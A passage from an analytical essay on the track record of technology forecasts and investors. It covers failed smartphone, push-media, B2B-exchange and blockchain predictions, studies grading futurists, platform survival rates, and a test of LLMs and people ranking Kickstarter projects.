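| iOS (iPhone) | 15.3% | 17.2% | 13.1% |
| BlackBerry | 13.7% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Symbian | 0.2% | 0.1% | Not listed separately |
| Others | 4.6% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

The choice of quarter makes little difference. In the last three months of 2015, Windows Phone had 1.1%, according to Gartner (2016).

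Both firms based the forecast on the Nokia deal. Gartner said in its April 2011 press release that it had raised its estimate for Windows Phone "solely by virtue of Microsoft's alliance with Nokia". IDC's analysts expected Nokia's hardware and Microsoft's software to strengthen each other, according to MacRumors' *IDC Projects Windows Phone to Top iPhone in Market Share by 2015* (2011). Both firms seem to have assumed that Symbian's customers would move to Windows Phone. IDC forecast a 20.9% market share for Symbian in 2011 and the same share for Windows Phone in 2015. Gartner's corresponding figures were 19.2% and 19.5%.

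A phone maker can decide to change its software, but its customers can choose another brand when they replace their phones, and many of Nokia's did. Nokia's share of smartphone sales fell from 29% to 8% in little more than a year, according to the analyst Tomi Ahonen, quoted in Global Nerdy. By 2015, Gartner blamed Windows Phone's weakness on the appeal of "competing ecosystems", meaning the apps and services that came with other phones.

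A smaller firm, Pyramid Research, went much further in May 2011, predicting that Windows Phone would take nearly 40% of the market, slightly more than Android. It expected that Nokia would bring down handset prices, that Samsung, LG and Sony Ericsson would make Windows phones too, and that Android would lose its advantage of scale. By Ahonen's account, Sony had pulled out and LG had stopped making Windows phones within a year. Pyramid's forecast depended on several companies continuing to back a losing platform, even though each could switch to Android at any time.

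### Push media

Kelly and Wolf wrote in *PUSH!*, a March 1997 article in Wired magazine, that the web browser was "about to croak". They expected push media to take its place at the centre of online life. With push media, a company sends people news, video or advertising without waiting for them to click on a link. The best-known example was PointCast, a program that displayed news and advertisements on idle computer screens. By then, people had downloaded 1.7 million copies.

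They gave several reasons. Many users felt lost on the web, and in one survey half of regular users said they no longer explored and just visited the same sites. They argued that most people would rather have someone else choose for them, at least after a day's work, and that advertisers found web banners too small and would pay for something more like television. They expected faster connections and cheaper screens to remove the remaining obstacles. The Yankee Group, a market-research firm, predicted that within three years push would bring in nearly a third of a projected $19.1 billion in annual internet revenue, or about $6 billion.

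The browser survived, and most people used it to reach the companies that dominated the next decade of the internet, such as Google. Kelly and Wolf were right that people struggled to find good pages, but they assumed that the solution had to come from outside the web. Search engines solved much of the problem inside the browser.

Some of their detailed predictions look good today, such as traffic maps on mobile phones, a wrist device that warns of congestion on the way home, and advertising based on a person's location. But these products became common only after smartphones did, and an investor who bought shares in a push company in 1997 would have had no stake in the products.

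Kelly and Wolf also hedged, writing that the browser wouldn't disappear but would become invisible by spreading into every other program. That makes the headline claim hard to refute, because it would fit the evidence whether the browser died out or succeeded. Their clearer claim, that web pages would soon lose their central place, was wrong.

### Business-to-business exchanges

In 2000, Gartner forecast that companies would buy $7.29 trillion of goods and services from one another online in 2004, up from $145 billion in 1999. To reach that figure, the market had to more than double every year. InternetNews' *B2B Outlook in 2004* gives the regional forecasts, including $2.84 trillion for North America and $2.34 trillion for Europe. One Gartner analyst said there was "no stopping the tidal wave", and the analysts pointed to large established companies, such as BMW, Philips and British Telecom,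 that were already moving their purchasing online.

Many entrepreneurs made the more specific forecast that the trade would pass through independent exchanges. These were websites where many buyers and sellers of, say, steel or medical supplies could meet, and they would earn a fee on each sale. Many start-ups entered the market. A study by George Day, Adam Fein and Gregg Ruppersberger, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises, then projected that the number of exchanges would fall by 88%, from 1,520 in 2001 to 180 in 2003, and the collapse was already well under way.

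The founders assumed that companies bought mainly on price, but buyers also cared about quality, reliability and the service they got from suppliers they knew, and they worried about leaking data to competitors. Suppliers didn't want to compete on price alone. An auction might save money on a part but damage a relationship built over years. Some exchanges survived by giving up on the original idea. Neoforma, for example, started as an open market for medical products and became a software company that helped existing trading partners do business.

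Gartner's $7.29 trillion forecast for 2004 could have been right even though the exchanges failed, because companies could still order online through private networks, which many of them preferred. We can't check the forecast without a worldwide total for 2004 that counts the same transactions Gartner counted. An investor in 2000 could have correctly predicted the growth of online trade and still lost everything they invested in an exchange.

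Day and his colleagues explained the collapse by distinguishing two kinds of market. In a "breakthrough" market, such as eBay's sales between private individuals, technology creates a kind of trade that barely existed, and the first company has the advantage. In a "re-formed" market, technology improves an existing trade, and established companies are more likely to win. The distinction fits the exchanges well but is harder to apply in advance. Knowledge at Wharton classed much of online retailing as a re-formed market, an updated catalogue business. It gave that as the reason Amazon was working with large retailers such as Target, but Amazon later became far bigger than Target.

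### Fat protocols

Joel Monegro's *Fat Protocols*, a forecast about blockchains published by the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures in 2016, resembles today's AI forecasts more closely than the other predictions in this section do. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain by following a common set of rules, called a protocol. Companies build applications on top, such as exchanges for trading digital currencies. Monegro argued that the protocol layer would capture most of the value and the applications only a fraction. He wrote that the opposite had happened on the web, where the protocols that carry web pages and email earned investors almost nothing while Google and Facebook became enormous.

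Monegro argued that the market value of a blockchain protocol "always grows faster" than the combined value of the applications built on it. He gave two reasons. First, a blockchain's data are open to everyone, so users can easily switch between applications, and competition keeps the applications' profits down. Second, most blockchains have a token, a digital coin that people need in order to use them. When an application succeeds, more people need the token, while existing holders keep theirs in the hope of further gains, so the price rises. The higher price attracts more developers, who build more applications.

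Nine years later, the result depended on the measure used. The figures are for the third quarter of 2025 and come from 1kx's *2025 Onchain Revenue Report* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 protocols but excludes Bitcoin's market value. In these figures, "protocol" can also mean an application with its own token.

| Measure | Blockchains | Finance applications |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users' fees | 12% | 73% |
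| Share of market value | 91% | 6% |
| Market value divided by annual fees (median) | 3,902 | 17 |

Monegro was right by market value but badly wrong by fees. Including Bitcoin, worth about $2.2 trillion, would raise the base layer's share of market value to about 97%. Blockchains collected 56% of the fees in 2021, when speculators were willing to pay a lot for each transaction. As the networks became more efficient, the average transaction fee fell from $0.63 in the second half of 2021 to $0.09 in the first half of 2025, and the base layer's income fell with it. 1kx, a venture firm that invests in this industry, describes blockchains as becoming commoditized infrastructure.

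The market-value comparison also leaves out some of the largest application businesses, because the 91% doesn't include shares in exchanges run by ordinary companies. Those exchanges took an estimated $19 billion in fees in the first half of 2025, about nine times what the blockchains took. If prices eventually follow income, the thesis should fail on market value as well, but token buyers have evidently not expected that so far.

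In Placeholder's *Thin Applications* (January 2020), Monegro defended the thesis but warned that the layer that captures the most value needn't offer the best return. If an investor buys $10 million of Ethereum's token when the network is worth $15 billion, the network must gain $60 billion in value for the holding to reach $50 million. A $1 million investment for 10% of a start-up reaches $50 million if the company gains $490 million in value and the stake isn't diluted.

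He also recalled a 2014 prediction that applications built this way would dominate new online services within a decade. At the time of the update, he thought the framework was holding up. In 2024, most new online services still didn't run on blockchains.

A shorter-term forecast about the same market is also doing badly. Late in 2025, 1kx projected $32.2 billion of fees for 2026. Second-quarter fees were on course for only $2.7 billion, down 23% from the first quarter, according to 1kx's *2026 Onchain Revenue Report* (2026). First-half fees would then total about $6 billion, and the second half would need more than four times as much to meet the forecast.

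### Forecasts that came true

In 2011, both firms correctly predicted that Android would lead the smartphone market in 2015, although their forecasts are famous for their Windows Phone predictions. They also expected Symbian to vanish. In 2010, Symbian still had 37.6% of the market and Android 22.7%, according to Engadget's *Gartner* (2011). A persistence forecast, which assumes that shares stay the same, would have missed Android's 2015 share by 62 percentage points, while Gartner missed it by 36. Gartner also beat persistence on Symbian and BlackBerry, but it did much worse on Windows Phone. Its forecast was off by 18 points, while keeping its own 2011 estimate of 5.6% would have given an error of about 4.

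Gartner's forecast for the iPhone was good, and the reasoning behind it was right. Gartner assumed Apple would protect its profit margins instead of cutting prices to gain market share, so it expected Apple's share to slip from 19.4% in 2011 to 17.2% in 2015. The actual share was 13.1% in the third quarter of 2015 and 17.7% in the fourth, when Apple had just released new models. IDC's forecast of 15.3% is close to the average of those two quarters.

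Gartner correctly predicted that Windows Phone would reach third place, but it also expected the platform to rise to second by 2015, which did not happen. Windows Phone was third in the third quarter of 2014, with 3.0% of sales, and still third a year later, with 1.7%. Third place was worth little to an investor because Android and the iPhone together had nearly 98% of the market by then.

Both firms underestimated how large the smartphone market would become. Gartner predicted sales of 1.1 billion smartphones in 2015, according to *Android smartphone share to rise, prices to fall* (2011), but third-quarter sales of 353 million imply a rate of about 1.4 billion a year. An investor who bet on smartphones in general would have done well. Picking Android as the winner was of limited help, because Google gave the software to phone makers for free. An investor couldn't tell from market share alone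 whether Google, Samsung or a chip supplier would keep the profits.

IDC also got some Itanium forecasts right. In December 2002, it predicted that 2003 wouldn't be a good year for the chip and that companies would be slow to adopt 64-bit computing, as The Register (2003) reported. Itanium sales in 2003 were $479 million, while IDC had once expected $28 billion for 2004. In early 2004, analysts largely agreed that Intel would have to make a 64-bit chip compatible with its older ones, which it did, though they disagreed about when. These forecasts concerned one product and the near future, and in 2003 they were less exciting than the prospect of a new $28 billion market.

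### Opposite lessons from the same history

Investors often use past technology shifts to argue about which layer of the AI stack will win. Many who expect applications to win point to the web, where Google and Facebook made fortunes on top of protocols that nobody owned. Monegro used the same example before arguing that blockchains would be different. Other investors look at business software and conclude that the greatest value lies in the lower layers.

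Lauten and George, the Andreessen Horowitz partners who compared AI with earlier shifts in computing, studied the revenue of 262 listed companies that sell software to businesses. Total revenue rose from $99 billion in 2003 to $587 billion in early 2023, while customers moved from running software on their own machines to renting it over the internet. Infrastructure, such as databases and cloud platforms, fell from roughly 70% of the total to 60%, and applications rose from 30% to 40%.

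| Layer | 2003 revenue (approximate) | 2023 revenue | Growth | Added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $69 billion | $356 billion | 5 times | $287 billion |
| Applications | $30 billion | $231 billion | 8 times | $201 billion |

Applications grew faster and gained share, but infrastructure stayed larger and added more revenue. Both sides can therefore cite the same study, using growth rates to argue for applications or dollar amounts to argue for infrastructure.

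The figures for new companies are just as ambiguous. By 2023, companies that went public after the dot-com crash had about half of the application revenue but only 40% of the infrastructure revenue. Lauten and George suggest that customers find it easier to replace an application than the systems underneath it. But these companies still earned more from infrastructure (about $142 billion, or 40% of $356 billion) than from applications ($112 billion).

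Lauten and George expected a new infrastructure layer to emerge with AI and thought it might produce the biggest winners. They compared OpenAI's early lead in models with Amazon's in cloud computing, where the three largest providers still ranked in the order they had entered the market. The comparison weakened in 2026, when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue. The biggest new businesses of the cloud era also belonged to established companies, since Amazon and Microsoft were publicly listed long before they sold cloud services.

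The layer beneath applications also differs between the two histories. Nobody can charge for using the web's basic protocols, so the protocols themselves couldn't have made much money however useful they became, whereas Amazon owns its data centres and charges customers to use them. An AI model that anyone can download somewhat resembles the protocols, and a model available only from Anthropic resembles Amazon's data centres. To decide which history's lesson applies to a product, investors need to know who owns it and how easily customers can replace it, as well as its position in the stack.

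Lauten and George warn that one platform shift can't establish a general law. Their sample is also limited to companies that reached the stock market, so it leaves out start-ups that failed or stayed private, and they measure revenue, not profit or investors' returns.

### Why famous cases aren't a base rate

Most of these failed forecasts are well known because they failed. Forecasts that turn out roughly right usually don't make headlines the way a $26.6 billion miss does. Engadget admitted that it loved making fun of analysts' long-term forecasts. Global Nerdy returned to the Windows Phone predictions for years and later joked about how much advertising money the original post had made.

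When people mostly repeat the predictions that failed, a list of famous predictions can consist largely of failures at almost any true failure rate. Suppose forecasters make 1,000 predictions and 300 turn out badly wrong. People still talk about one in five of those, but only one in a hundred of the rest. The list of famous predictions then contains 60 failures and 7 successes, so about 90% of it is failures. If 700 predictions had been badly wrong, the list would contain 140 failures and 3 successes, or about 98% failures. The two lists look nearly the same, although the true failure rate is more than twice as high in the second case.

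Selection can also make past forecasts look better than they were. A venture capital firm has good reason to publicize the winners it spotted early, and a history of successful companies leaves out the equally confident investors who backed their rivals. Combining lists of famous failures and successes doesn't reliably cancel the two biases, because nobody knows how strong either one is.

Successful forecasts are also hard to count. Gartner's 2011 table has six figures for 2015, and three of them (iOS, Symbian and "others") were within five percentage points of the third-quarter result. The same three of IDC's six figures were also that close. Calling this six successes out of twelve would be misleading, because the shares in each table have to add up to 100%, so an error for one platform forces errors elsewhere. The two firms were also reacting to the same announcement from Nokia, so their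 shared error on Windows Phone is closer to one mistake than two.

The explanations have a similar weakness. Once a forecast has failed, people can easily find the assumption that was wrong, but successful forecasts contain bad assumptions too, and few people look for them. Nokia's announcement led Gartner to a correct forecast for Symbian and a badly wrong one for Windows Phone. To find out how often such reasoning works, researchers need a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out, including forgotten ones.

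## How often technology forecasts come true and platforms survive

A few researchers have avoided the bias towards famous cases by scoring whole collections of forecasts, such as every prediction in a book or a magazine's annual lists. The success rates they found range from 3% to 76%. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the range comes from how the researchers defined success. Some asked only whether a technology existed by the forecast date, while others asked whether it arrived on time or became a large business.

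### Did the technology exist?

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the whole list. According to Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, the eight panelists independently graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

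About 45% of the forecasts passed. The panel gave some of its best grades to cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. It gave some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those about computers and communication were right, but no more than 50% were right in any other field.

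Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected many more of their 100 innovations to happen. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser thinks means they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. He points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the first 100 were more likely than that. If they had given each of the 100 a probability of 90%, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50%.

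*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a similar difference between fields. The paper draws 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they knew enough about from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather and process information, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

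Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This fits both studies, but neither tested it. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are "far from obvious".

Their standard was also fairly easy to meet, because a forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in experimental use. A few of the forecasts contradicted each other. One source predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry laser weapons, while two others predicted that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft. The sources disagreed in the same way about electromagnetic guns. These four forecasts, about half of which were bound to be right, were among the nine about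 weapons fired at visible targets, a group that scored 0.50.

### Did it arrive on time?

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also checked timing in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast passed only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would pass if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of the forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. The long-range forecasts did worse even though the rule gave them more room for error, with a 12-year window for a 20-year forecast and a three-year window for a five-year forecast.

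Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, but forecasts from experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, on time or not. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Investors need to know both, because a company can run out of money before its market develops.

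They also found that forecasters predicted events too late about as often as too early. That is some evidence against the popular view that technology forecasters are always too optimistic about dates.

### Did it become a large business?

In 2001, and every year from 2003, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose ten technologies that it predicted would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked up sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 technologies chosen from 2001 to 2005.

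| Annual sales, mostly in 2015 | Number of the magazine's choices |
|---|---|
| More than $100 billion | 1 |
| $10–50 billion | 3 |
| $1–10 billion | 8 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7 |
| Less than $100 million | 14 |
| Too vague to measure | 7 |

Only four of the 40 technologies had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Funk measured some technologies generously, for example by using sales of "big data" for data mining and sales of "smart grids" for power grid control.

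Unlike Kott and Perconti, Funk also looked for successes the forecasters had missed. He found eight technologies that reached the market after 2003, had sales above $10 billion by 2015 and never appeared on the magazine's lists. They included smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion) and tablets ($60 billion). The magazine's only pick related to smartphones in those years was cell-phone viruses. Funk took the eight from the business press, knowing they had succeeded, so they show that the magazine missed large markets but not what share of them it missed.

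Funk blames the magazine's reliance on university researchers. Many of its choices, such as metabolomics and synthetic biology, sound like research fields, while the technologies it missed were mostly products and services.

The results also depend on when the forecasts are scored. *Technology Review* chose natural language processing, the use of computers to handle human language, in 2001. Funk put its sales at $1–5 billion, so it wasn't one of his four large successes. Language models belong to the same field, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue from them alone is now several times that amount. An investor who backed the idea in 2001 would have been right about the technology but roughly 20 years early, and most of the companies that now earn money from it didn't exist then.

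### A falling cost doesn't identify the winner

In these studies, forecasters did best when they predicted that a steadily improving technology would keep improving, so investors have good reason to take such predictions seriously. But to pick the winning layer, investors also have to predict the effects of that improvement, including who will profit from it.

A forecast can be right about prices but wrong about their effects. Patrick Dixon, a British futurist, predicted in 1998 that phone lines would become much cheaper, and they did. He concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead. Similarly, the argument that AI models are becoming a commodity has been right about their price but wrong so far about model makers' revenue.

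Kott and Perconti recommend scoring whether a technology is ready rather than whether it is adopted, because scoring adoption mixes in "market and competitive conditions". That makes sense for an army deciding which research to fund, but those conditions are most of what an investor needs to predict.

Funk thinks forecasters can predict new products by watching components improve. Apple's app-based phone became practical once flash memory was cheap, and all 12 large markets he lists depended on better electronics or a faster internet, whether or not forecasters predicted them. This could help an investor guess which kinds of product will become possible. But Nokia's Windows phones also benefited from cheap memory, and rivals can usually buy the same components, so watching components is much less useful for choosing between companies.

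None of these studies scored forecasts of which company or layer would make the most profit. So neither the 80% success rate for computing forecasts nor the 10% rate for *Technology Review* is evidence about whether investors can pick the winning layer.

### How strictly to grade

The blogger Dan Luu graded predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, counting a prediction as correct only if it was true as written. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several other futurists made predictions too vague to grade.

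Kurzweil's score depends heavily on how his predictions are graded. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu graded the same list and accepted only 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate. For example, Kurzweil predicted that in the early 2000s, translating telephones would let people speak to each other in different languages. Luu marked this wrong because phones couldn't do it usefully by 2010, though a generous grader might call it right but early.

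Luu then looked at people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got about half of them right. Luu thinks Yegge did well because he knew software in detail, while the futurists had only a superficial understanding of most of their subjects. This is plausible, but nine predictions is a small sample, and Luu chose Yegge because his predictions had seemed good. Detailed knowledge also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain significant market share.

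Microsoft's executives did much better in the 1990s. In internal memos, they predicted that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system, unless Microsoft prevented it. Luu was impressed by the memos, although they had too few dates for him to score. The executives even foresaw how Microsoft could fail to control the internet, and it failed anyway. They had far more money and influence than any investor, but they couldn't make sure that Microsoft owned the platform they had correctly predicted would win.

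The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his public bets. According to Luu, Caplan mostly waits for someone to make a rash prediction and then bets against it. This is a good way to win bets, but it almost never identifies a big change before it is likely. An investor with the same strategy would avoid many bad companies but probably miss Nvidia.

### Karnofsky's case for the futurists

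Holden Karnofsky is more optimistic in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Then co-head of Open Philanthropy, he asked Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right about the future. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead, and its last column counts every ambiguous case and near miss as a failure.

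| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | Share right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. He also found that some of the correct predictions could hardly have been wrong, such as a claim that people "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity. Counting every near miss and ambiguous case as wrong lowers the scores by 4 to 9 percentage points, but all three writers still score far above Luu's futurists. Removing the predictions that were too vague to fail would change the scores further, by an unknown amount.

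The difficulty of the predictions matters at least as much. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were much safer, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Heinlein got one right out of the 17 difficult predictions that Arb could clearly mark right or wrong.

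Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but express too much confidence in them. He rightly argues that overconfidence and an inability to predict are separate faults. If someone picks ten events, each with a 10% chance, and four happen, the picks are very informative even if the forecaster claimed to be 90% sure of each.

But nobody knows whether Kahn and Wiener's innovations, or Asimov's, had a 10% or a 60% chance when they made their lists. Muehlhauser (2019) raises this as one of his main objections in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. He looked for studies of how well people forecast ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Most had no benchmark, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend, so a high score could mean either skill or easy questions.

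He also found that many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others were clear enough, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

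Muehlhauser adds that few forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check. Researchers also can't easily tell why some methods did better, because the forecasters who used them were often answering different questions. Open Philanthropy paid for Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which aimed to check at least 400 forecasts. Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

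Karnofsky's standard is reasonable for his purpose, which is to judge whether people should take forecasts about advanced AI seriously. Even a modest success rate might be enough for that. Investors need a stricter standard. If most investors already expect an event, the price of a company that would benefit from it probably reflects this, and predicting the event correctly earns nothing extra. The missing benchmark is therefore a much bigger problem for investors than for Karnofsky.

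### How many platforms survive

Investors can also start from what happened to earlier companies. In *The Future of Platforms*, Cusumano, Yoffie and Gawer (2020) studied digital platforms, businesses that bring different groups together and become more useful as more people join. They used Forbes magazine's list of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies to find the 43 largest platforms of 1995 to 2015 in personal computing, internet services and mobile devices. They then used company reports to identify 209 direct competitors that had failed or disappeared as independent companies.

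The two basic types of platform are innovation platforms and transaction platforms. Other companies build products on an innovation platform, as app developers do on the iPhone. People use a transaction platform, such as Uber or Airbnb, to trade or exchange information. A hybrid company operates both types. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) gives the number of each type, which makes it possible to calculate the share that succeeded.

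| Type | Large successes | Failures | Successes as a share of the total | Average life of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 18 | 21 | 46% | 5.0 years |
| Transaction | 25 | 174 | 13% | 4.5 years |
| Hybrid | Not listed separately | 14 | – | 7.4 years |
| All | 43 | 209 | 17% | 4.9 years |

The 17% isn't a true survival rate, because the sample includes only platforms that became one of the world's largest listed companies, which counted as successes, and platforms that disappeared, which counted as failures. It leaves out private and medium-sized platforms that stayed in business. Including them would raise the rate, while including the many start-ups that probably died too early to leave much of a record would lower it. The failures were also all American, according to an article by Cusumano and colleagues reprinted in BusinessDay, while Forbes's list covers the whole world.

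Early shareholders may still have done very well if a platform disappeared because a larger rival bought it at a high price.

Half of the failed platforms lasted three years or less, but the average is higher because some lasted much longer. Eastwood's *Digital platforms* reports that business-to-business marketplaces, browsers and ride-sharing platforms typically lasted less than three years. If an investor's chosen platform fails, it will therefore often fail well before a five-year forecast ends. These figures cover only platforms that failed, so they don't mean that half of all new platforms fail within three years.

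Success can also be temporary, so a count of winners can depend on the year it is made. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 95% of the browser market in 2004, and pundits declared that Microsoft had won. By 2016 its share had fallen to 5%, after Firefox and then Google's Chrome took its users.

Successful platforms are very profitable while they last. The 43 platforms had operating profits of 21% of sales, compared with 12% for 100 other companies in the same businesses, and their market value was more than twice as high. A low success rate therefore doesn't by itself make platforms a bad investment.

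The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, studied a different sample, made up of 57 business ecosystems in 11 sectors. A business ecosystem is a network of companies whose products depend on one another. Fewer than 15% were sustainable in the long run. This is close to the 17% in the other study, but the two studies define success differently, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

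### Which past cases resemble an AI layer?

A base rate depends on the reference class, the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Several classes from the platform studies could apply to AI, and their base rates differ a lot.

A new model maker looks like an innovation platform, because other companies build products on its models. The base rate of survival for innovation platforms is 46%. But customers can switch models more easily than they can leave Windows or the iPhone, so the 17% rate for all platforms might be a better guide.

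The OECD's count of 47 language-model developers gives a rough check on the two rates. There would be about 22 giant listed companies if 46% of the developers reached that size, and about eight if 17% did. It seems very unlikely that 22 giants would be selling similar products, so 46% is probably a poor starting point for this group, even though its description fits these developers better.

Choosing the wrong reference class makes a forecast less accurate. If the true chance is 17% and a forecaster says 46%, the expected Brier score is about 0.22, compared with 0.14 for someone who says 17% (lower is better). An investor can reduce this risk by trying several classes. The choice of class matters little if an investment looks good even at 17%, but the case for an investment that makes sense only at 46% rests almost entirely on that choice.

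Neither rate fits Anthropic or OpenAI any longer. Anthropic is already a very large listed company, so it would probably count as a success if Cusumano and colleagues repeated their study today. The useful rate for Anthropic is how often companies that are already very large keep their position, which the platform studies don't measure.

For most application companies, venture-backed start-ups that sold business software are a closer reference class than platforms. Harvey, for example, can succeed without outside developers or a marketplace, so it isn't really a platform.

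Forecasting how a whole layer will do is even harder, because there are very few earlier industries with layers to compare it with. Applications won on the web but not in business software, at least by total revenue, and in blockchains the result depends on the measure. Applications therefore won in one or two of the three cases.

Three cases can't support a useful base rate. If applications won one of the three, the standard 95% confidence interval for how often they win runs from about 1% to 91%. Even that range assumes the three cases are independent and typical, which famous cases often aren't. An investor who gives applications an 80% chance of winning in AI needs evidence about AI to support that number, because the history of earlier layers is consistent with almost any number.

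## How well investors pick winners, and why a low hit rate can still pay

To beat the base rates, an investor has to judge companies or themes better than chance. Venture capitalists put a lot of effort into this. The average firm considers 200 new companies for every four it backs (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025). If these firms can tell good companies from bad ones, their judgments when they invest should predict how those companies do later.

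*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) found almost no relation between the scores one successful venture firm gave its deals when it invested and how those deals turned out. The paper also showed that most venture investments lose money.

The firm may still have been good at choosing which companies to fund. It had presumably liked every company it funded, and ranking companies within the best 2% of applicants is harder than telling that 2% apart from the rest. A better test would need forecasts for a whole group of ventures, including ones most investors would have turned down.

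### Thirty ventures ranked in advance

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran such a test on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products still in development. They asked people and AI models which of 30 live technology projects from the United States, each seeking at least $10,000, would raise the most money. They collected the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and registered them publicly. The campaigns closed during November. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the results.

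All the rankings were based on the same project summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name, the money raised so far and the backers' comments. Nineteen models each compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons per model, and Csaszar and colleagues ranked the projects by number of wins. A group of 346 American managers shared the same comparisons, judging three pairs each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three MBA students or recent graduates, with experience in fields such as venture capital and investment banking, each ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera.

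The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect, around 0 if it is random and −1 if it is exactly backwards. For n projects without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
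| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

By the formula, the best model's ranking of a project was typically off by about 6 ranks (the root-mean-square error), the best investor's by about 9 and a random order's by about 12. With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck, so neither the managers nor the weakest investor clearly beat guessing. The difference between the best model and the best investor is also somewhat uncertain (p = 0.063).

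The best model was the top scorer of 19, so its score probably includes some luck. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, using only models. The correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5 were again among the strongest. In the first test, combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation to 0.67.

Since the models succeeded, the summaries evidently contained enough information to predict much of the order, but most of the people didn't extract it. So the unpredictability of the future doesn't fully explain the investors' weak results.

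Three people with MBA training can't represent the venture industry, though, and none of them had a senior partner's long record. The managers weren't professional investors, and each saw only six projects. Raising money on Kickstarter isn't the same as building a profitable company. The forecasts covered only a few weeks, so competitors had little time to react, and the forecasters didn't have to value a stake in the company. Someone forecasting which AI layer will win has to consider profitability, competitors' reactions and valuation over several years.

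### Fast growth is a poor guide to future profit

Investors can also back whichever companies are already growing fastest, without judging their ideas. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, tested how long such growth lasts. Among US listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year, they counted those that grew faster than the median every year for five years. If one year's growth had no bearing on the next, 0.5⁵ of the companies, or 3.1%, would do so.

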